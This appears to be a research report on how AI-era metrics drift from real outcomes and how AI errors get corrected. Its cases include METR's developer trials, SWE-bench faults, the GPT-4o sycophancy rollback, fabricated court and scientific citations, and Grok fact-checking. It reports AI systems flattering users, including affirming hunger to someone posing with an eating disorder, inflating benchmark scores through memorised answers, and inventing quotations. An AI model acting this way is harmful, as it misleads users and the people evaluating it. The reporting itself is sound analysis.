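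## Cases where the measured figure and the real result came apart

Researchers can tell whether an institution has drifted from its goals only where somebody has measured both the proxy and the real result, so an error rate alone isn't enough. Software is the best documented field, because developers record every change to a program, who checked it and whether anyone later undid it.

When a figure and a result don't match, people may have misjudged the result, or the figure may have been a poor proxy from the start. A third possibility is *proxy drift*, in which the gap widens because people or training methods optimize for the proxy. A city complaint count that has always missed one grievance in three is a poor proxy, but it hasn't drifted. If it missed one in ten until the council began to reward depots for low counts, and one in three afterwards, it has drifted. To show drift, researchers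 need to measure the gap at least twice, with pressure on the proxy in between.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether developers can tell how much AI speeds them up (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

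Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent, respectively.

The developers recorded their own time on each task, so the same people who logged the longer times still thought they had worked faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

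The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. AI cut task time by an estimated 18 per cent for ten of the original developers and by 4 per cent for 47 new ones, though a small slowdown remains possible for both groups. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

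The update doesn't include a new comparison of developers' perceived and measured speed, so it can't show whether they have become better at judging how fast they work. It does show that such trials are getting harder to run, because they need people who will work without AI, and those most convinced of AI's value are the least willing to do so.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers could be right, because a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in one hour instead of three, yet the dashboard might add little to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely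 at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see finished work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

In the first trial, developers clearly misjudged their own speed. This isn't evidence of drift, because Becker and colleagues measured the gap between perceived and actual speed only once, and nobody was rewarding developers for feeling fast. The misjudgment could still mislead a company that chose its tools by asking its staff.

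### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and a program then runs tests the model hasn't seen. AI companies began reporting scores on it in 2024.

A METR study published in March (METR, 2026) compared these tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, so METR used that rate as its standard for the models. Even by that standard, they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes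 that passed the tests. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

The maintainers rejected some fixes because they didn't solve the problem or because they broke other code. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and some of those may have worked. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually revise a fix after a maintainer objected. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, but it warns against taking a score of 60 per cent to mean that a model can resolve 60 per cent of real problems.

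METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. It appeared to widen by 9.6 points a year between mid-2024 and late 2025, but METR calls this weak evidence. When the researchers kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the trend fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12. In one of the three projects, the gap seemed to narrow.

Drift would mean that maintainers accept a shrinking share of the fixes that pass the tests. The gap in points could widen reliably without drift, simply because newer models pass more tests. The maintainers reviewed 30 passing fixes by the oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 63 by the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they had rejected half in each case, the number of rejected fixes would have risen from 15 to about 32, while the share accepted stayed the same. METR describes the last step in its series, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet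 4.5, as mostly an improvement in code quality, which is evidence against drift.

### Faults in the tests themselves

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems.

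Most of these faults made the models look worse than they were. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

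About 16 per cent of the benchmark's problems were faulty. A model working only from the problem descriptions might therefore reach only about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find any that were too lenient. METR mainly studied fixes that had passed the tests, and found many that maintainers wouldn't accept. The benchmark therefore contained errors in both directions, which partly cancel in the total score.

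OpenAI also found that the models' scores were inflated because the problems came from public projects and the models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of the original problems or fixes. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

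This comes closer to proxy drift than anything in METR's studies. By OpenAI's account, the benchmark gave a strong signal at first and a much weaker one later, as the models improved and trained on more of the answers. But the audit doesn't estimate how many points came from memory, and the companies may have collected the answers along with other public code, without trying to raise their scores.

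OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation about five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Many tests were again too strict, but some checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. AI agents working under human supervision judged that 4.1 per cent of the tasks had tests this weak, while human engineers put the share at 9.4 per cent.

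Models evidently got high scores despite the strict tests. The engineers judged 249 of the tasks to be broken, which leaves 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3 per cent means passing about 587 tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 by the agents' lower count of 200 broken tasks. Thin tests would explain some of these passes. In others, the model may have worked out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, guessed it or remembered it. The score alone doesn't show how the model passed these tasks, so it is hard to say whether 80.3 per cent was too generous or too harsh.

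The benchmarks' faults matter outside research because OpenAI uses results like these when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Anyone who took the scores at face value was misled to some extent, and many of the faults had been there from the start. Only the leaked answers suggest that the gap between scores and real performance grew over time.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

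Software helps people only after someone releases it and they use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, to see how far AI's effects extended from writing code to its release and use. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows activity after adoption as a multiple of the level expected without the tool.

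| What they counted | With autocomplete | With all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent with all three tools, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready, and having more code doesn't let them do these jobs much faster.

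Their model treats software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If human effort stays the same and the earlier stage produces $x$ times as much, the values they fitted imply that the next stage produces

$$y=\left(0.75\,x^{-3}+0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

times as much. With autocomplete, developers changed 3.28 times as many lines, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Applied five times in a row, it predicts 9 per cent more releases, compared with a measured 10 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59 per cent. Agents did better than the formula predicts at several stages, since they can also do some of the later work, so the bottleneck may ease as they improve.

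AI tools tend to write longer code than people do, which inflates line counts. But the drop-off continues from commits to releases, where code length matters much less.

Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared in most of them from the middle of 2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months, which the researchers estimated from ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

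With autocomplete, developers changed about three times as many lines per release as before, and with all three tools about 13 times as many. A manager who judged programmers by lines of code would now have a much worse measure. The gap between lines changed and software released widened, but the study doesn't show that anyone was trying to raise the number of lines. Writing code simply became easier. Lines of code were already a doubtful measure, and Becker and colleagues had timed fixed tasks because developers can produce more lines, commits or pull requests without getting more done.

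Demirer and colleagues cite a finding by Reimers and Waldfogel that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. Readers may still have gained. If the share of new books worth reading fell from one in ten to one in 20, three times as many books would still include 50 per cent more good ones. But the number of new titles would overstate the improvement, and readers would have to look through more bad books to find a good one.

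### A company that doubled its target figure

Unlike these studies, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed an organisation that had set itself a target and pushed towards it, as the council does when it rewards depots for low complaints. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of pull requests per engineer that it merged, or accepted into its code, each month. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

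| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their earlier level, but AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed a rise of about 46 per cent to AI.

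A public target gives people a reason to inflate the number of pull requests, for instance by splitting one change into several. The researchers ran four checks and found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, so the developers weren't padding the count with routine work. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose when each developer began to use AI and changed only slightly when the company announced the target. These checks don't measure what the new code accomplished, as He and colleagues acknowledge, but they are good evidence against the simplest kind of gaming.

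Code quality did not fall sharply either. The merge rate fell slightly, and so did the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results count against the prediction that optimizing for a proxy soon makes the real result worse, at least for faults that people notice within weeks. They are weaker evidence about minor errors, because developers usually undo a change only if they have found something wrong with it and think undoing it is worth the trouble. The researchers say that their measures miss many defects and would not show whether the code had become harder to maintain.

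The clearest change was that the share of merged pull requests with any human review fell from nine in ten at the start to about two in three by the end. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Because merging had come to require less scrutiny, a steady merge rate is weak evidence that quality held steady.

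*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that open-source projects close most pull requests written by people working with AI without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes also got about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of the same size by the same author.

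The company's reviewers were also doing more work in total. Its developers produced about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers. If the shares in the table apply to the same period, pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while those without one roughly quadrupled. Errors that only a careful reader would catch can now go unnoticed in many more pull requests, and the company's target figure counts all merged changes equally.

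## Cases of correction: what was caught, by whom and how fast

People catch some AI errors, and a few of these corrections are documented well enough to trace through the steps of noticing, attributing, agreeing and repairing. Examples involve a flattering chatbot, invented citations and social media companies' feeds. AI systems have also begun to do some of the correcting.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

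On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users soon complained. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, and ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explained what had happened. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the clicks probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

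Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and gave the update to a small number of users. The scores were generally good and the users seemed to like the model, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results and went ahead.

The episode lasted five days. By the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

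OpenAI could act this fast because it controlled the product and still had the old version. It also didn't need to know the cause before rolling back, and the explanation it published afterward was still an "early assessment" of which changes were responsible. A city council that discovers a fault in its complaint figures has no earlier version to restore.

In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user comparisons look good. That last promise addresses the actual mistake, but outsiders can't easily check how often OpenAI has kept it.

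### How much flattery remained

Restoring the old version undid the increase in sycophancy, but GPT-4o had been somewhat sycophantic before the update too. OpenAI later trained against sycophancy directly, using a reward signal that penalised sycophantic answers, according to its August 2025 system card for GPT-5. In the same document, OpenAI reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an internal sycophancy test, almost two-thirds lower than GPT-4o's 0.145.

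Outside researchers still find plenty of sycophancy in AI models. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on questions about personal conflicts and published the results in *Science* in 2026. According to misaligned bits' *Flatter Me*, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal conduct. If people approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60. The researchers had circulated their findings in 2025, so the 11 models didn't include the strongest ones of 2026.

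A model can also improve on one kind of sycophancy and not on another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes two tests. ELEPHANT measures how much a model validates the user's self-image, and SYCON Bench measures how soon a model gives up a position under pressure. GPT-5's lower score on OpenAI's test doesn't show how it would do on either. In July 2026, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* extended the testing to 106 models and to smaller cues, such as a "right?" at the end of a question.

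The cause also remains. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper from April 2026 which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Many users like warmth, and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, so many people objected that the company soon brought the old model back for paying customers.

The five-day repair therefore dealt with a sudden jump in flattery that millions of people could compare with the week before. Users have no such comparison for the milder flattery that remained. Researchers had to measure it against a human baseline, and reducing it has taken much longer than five days.

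### Invented cases in court filings

An invented citation is one of the easiest AI errors to check, since a reader only has to look up whether the cited case exists. In court, the other side's lawyers are also paid to find weaknesses in a filing, and a judge can punish whoever wrote it. Correction should therefore be more likely to work here than almost anywhere else.

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over ten cases that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison expected the story to spread so widely that it would "inoculate" other lawyers. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called that expectation naive.

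He was writing about a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It lists decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some where AI use was only alleged. The table combines a copy of the database with counts from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*; Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025); Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*; and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

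| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the date above |
|---|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | 129 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.7 |
| 8 May 2026 | 1,398 | 5.3 |
| 11 August 2026 | 1,870 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.2 |

Entries have arrived at about five a day throughout 2026. Some are older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the steady rate doesn't rule out a fall in new cases. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025. These reports can both be true if the number peaked in the first quarter.

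It is hard to say what part penalties played. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving a lawyer went from 4 in 2023 to 14, then 207, then 361 by mid-October 2026, so fines like the one in *Mata* clearly didn't stop the practice. They may have slowed it, since lawyers' use of AI was growing quickly over the same years. One court wrote in February 2025 that lesser sanctions had been "insufficient to deter the conduct", as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

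Courts have become harsher since. In February 2026 a New York judge ended a trademark case by ruling against a company whose lawyer had kept citing invented cases after warnings. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The reported fall in new cases of invented citations came soon after the February ruling. It may also reflect better checking by lawyers, late entries in the database, or judges no longer writing about every invented case.

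Most of the people concerned are unlikely to follow such news. About 59 per cent of the American entries involve people representing themselves, and someone who goes to court once in a lifetime may never have heard of the problem. Many of these people got only a warning. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000.

### Corrections that left the error in place

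Opposing lawyers and judges both catch invented citations, and judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' filings. The ABA Journal reports that in at least two cases a judge refused fees or other relief to lawyers who hadn't pointed out their opponents' AI errors.

Some invented cases are caught only after a decision has been issued. Georgia's Supreme Court set aside a trial court's order in May 2026 after finding invented and misrepresented cases, and a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award for a similar reason in April. Both are in Charlotin's list. Lawyers check cases in legal databases, so it also matters how those databases represent invented ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) covers this subject.

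Even people who know about an error often fix only part of it. In a Delaware dispute, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). An Oregon court found that another lawyer had deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them.

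A Louisiana lawyer's clerk caught fabricated quotes in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, which had produced the quotes, to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotes in the new version, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

These partial repairs matter because the harm lay in the less visible part of the error. Anyone who looks up a fake case name will find that the case doesn't exist, but a false account of a real case can mislead a busy judge. In Legal Reader's breakdown of 3,609 errors, 53 per cent were invented cases, 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real ones and 20 per cent were false quotations. Misdescriptions take longer to find, so their true share is probably higher.

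Automatic checking may help with both. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 excerpts with known errors and gave it to GPT-5, which could search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 caught every non-existent case, 84 per cent of the misrepresented ones, and 83 per cent of the misquotations. It caught only 18 per cent of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. These figures don't include false alarms, which would waste a court's time.

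Courts have little time to spare. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* quotes a judge who said that people without lawyers used to file one or two motions and "now they can file 10 motions in 20 minutes". The law cited in the document she had just dealt with was accurate but irrelevant to the case, and she had to read the document to find that out.

### Invented references in science

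Scientific papers have no opposing lawyer. Reviewers judge whether the research is sound, and few of them look up every reference.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count, based on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references had always been impossible to match to a real publication because of typing mistakes or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, a site for papers not yet peer reviewed, and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a similar site for social science and law. The researchers estimate that the four collections they studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

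Most of the affected papers contain only a few, scattered among real ones. This is close to the pattern the wider argument assumes, in which many ordinary authors each let a few minor errors through.

Moderation, peer review and editing remove some invented references. arXiv's moderators don't check references systematically, but they reject papers with invented ones more often than others. Still, 78.8 per cent of the invented references got through. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained after publication. If both rates applied to the same papers, about two-thirds of the invented references would survive all three safeguards.

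AI specialists did no better. At least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025 contained fabricated citations, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the main American conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. People outside the review process found all these errors after the papers had been accepted.

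Penalties are harder to trace than in court, because this research found no equivalent of Charlotin's database. Zhao and colleagues mention a professor in Hong Kong who resigned as associate dean over AI-made references. They saw no sign that the number of such references was levelling off when their data ended in 2025.

One wrong reference in a list of fifty does little damage, but universities use citation counts to judge researchers, and these errors favour prominent scientists. When an invented reference named a real scientist, that scientist had on average 69 per cent more publications than those named in comparable real references. Invented references make up only 0.4 per cent of references, so their direct effect on anyone's citation count must be tiny. But the far more numerous real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, and checking whether cited papers exist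 cannot correct that bias.

Zhao and colleagues say detection is probably easiest in science, because it has complete indexes and clear citation rules. They expect detection to be worse in policy reports, medical notes and company records, where checkers have no comparable index to search. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

### Social media feeds

Both sides of the argument cite social media, where companies have used clicks and other reactions to decide what people see for well over a decade. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a feed trained to maximise clicks can get more of them by making its users' views more extreme, since people with extreme views are easier to predict. He blames such systems for helping to revive fascism and weaken democratic institutions. His mechanism is possible, but he doesn't measure its effects.

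Facebook tried to replace a bad proxy in January 2018. It had found that people were passively watching videos, so it changed the feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it measured with points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. Staff warned that the new measure rewarded outrage, according to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021. One political party in Poland told the company that its posts had gone from about half negative to 80 per cent negative.

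The *Washington Post* reported that Facebook gave the angry emoji five times the weight of a like in 2017 and didn't cut this to zero until September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall. Staff had taken much less time to notice the problem and identify its cause than the company took to agree to fix it. This fits Clarke's point that people may leave a known problem alone when fixing it seems to require sacrifices.

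In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested whether the feeds changed what people believed. For three months around the 2020 American election, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. The samples included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and polarisation hardly changed. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources also found little effect on attitudes.

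This is strong evidence against a large and rapid effect on individual users. It is weaker evidence about society, because the experiment changed only what some users saw, while parties and newspapers kept writing for the ordinary feed. The Polish party's shift would have reached both groups. Meta, which owns Facebook and cooperated in the research, had also introduced emergency measures against misinformation at the time, so the ordinary feed probably contained less of it than usual.

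In a later experiment on X (Gauthier et al., *Nature*, 2026), people who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one did move towards conservative positions on some issues. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the new accounts the algorithm had led them to. If so, turning off a system that optimises the wrong thing doesn't undo what it has already changed.

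Russell's claim goes well beyond this evidence. But Facebook's correction doesn't help the sceptics' case much, since the company rewarded anger for about three years before stopping.

### Chatbots that check other people's claims

AI can also raise the correction rate. On X, anyone can reply to a post to ask the chatbot Grok whether it is true, and they usually get an answer within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* counted about 1.7 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

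Grok's answers are fairly good by the standard of human checkers, who often disagree. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that, on 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. In an earlier version of the research, the gap was wider, at 54.5 against 64 per cent. Reading Grok's answers moved people's beliefs towards the truth about as much as professional fact-checks do, although people's politics affected how they responded when they knew the answer came from Grok.

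Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests from early 2026 for Grok to check posts on X. Of the posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4 per cent true. Much of the demand for checking therefore came from people who doubted something that was probably right. X's Community Notes, which volunteers write, can't help these people because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts people asked about had a note on display.

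Grok answers far more questions than the volunteers do, but *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges, found that Grok's answers often reach only a small audience. A displayed note is visible to everyone who sees the post. In terms of the four steps, Grok helps one person notice an error but doesn't change the post. Submissions of Community Notes fell sharply around the time Grok became available in replies. People may be asking Grok instead of writing notes, which would mean fewer readers see a public correction, but the timing alone doesn't prove this.

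Only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most users had no easy way to verify what it told them. Perplexity agreed with about four in five of Grok's verdicts, but this is only modest evidence that the verdicts were right, because different models often make the same mistakes. Fact-checking is even harder when news is breaking. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties in June 2025, when fake and recycled footage of strikes was spreading faster than reliable reports.

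Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most of the chatbots tested in *Just Asking Questions* (2025) answered questions about conspiracy theories with facts, though a version of Grok with a "Fun Mode" tended to joke about them instead.

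Models can also persuade people of false claims. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that people believed true headlines less after a model had wrongly labelled them false. In one set of experiments described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling GPT-4o to persuade with facts made it more persuasive but less accurate, with 62 per cent of its claims accurate compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

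### How the cases compare

| Case | Who noticed | How long repair took | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Some testers, then users | Five days | Milder flattery, and advice people had already taken |
| Invented cases in court | Opposing lawyers and judges | From a day to many months | False descriptions of real cases |
| Invented references in papers | Mostly outside researchers | Often never repaired | Most of those in preprints, even after publication |
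| Facebook's reward for anger | Facebook's staff | About three years | Rewards for other kinds of engagement |
| Doubtful posts on X | Users who asked Grok | Seconds for an answer | The post, usually without a note |

Visibility helped in every case, but it doesn't fully explain the differences between them. An invented reference in a paper is as easy to look up as an invented case in a court filing, but it is far more likely to survive, because in court somebody gains by exposing it. Facebook's staff could see the angry emoji's effects, but the decision was up to people who worried about losing engagement. OpenAI acted within days when its users were complaining, but took 18 months to give up the faulty SWE-bench Verified.

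The error in the city council's complaint figure is unlikely to be caught, because nobody can see the missing letters and no opponent has a reason to look for them.

The record also overrepresents corrected errors, because an error enters it only when somebody catches it. Charlotin's database contains no case in which everyone, including the judge and the opposing lawyers, believed an invented citation. Vaquill makes the same point about AI-assisted filings that nobody challenged. A list of 2,184 caught cases can't show whether the correction rate is, for example, 90 per cent or 5 per cent.

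Zhao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing all references with an earlier baseline, whether or not anyone had complained. Their estimate for one year is nearly 70 times the number of decisions in Charlotin's whole database. The two figures count different things, so the gap doesn't show that scientists are more careless than lawyers. But it suggests how much larger the total can look when a count includes unreported errors.
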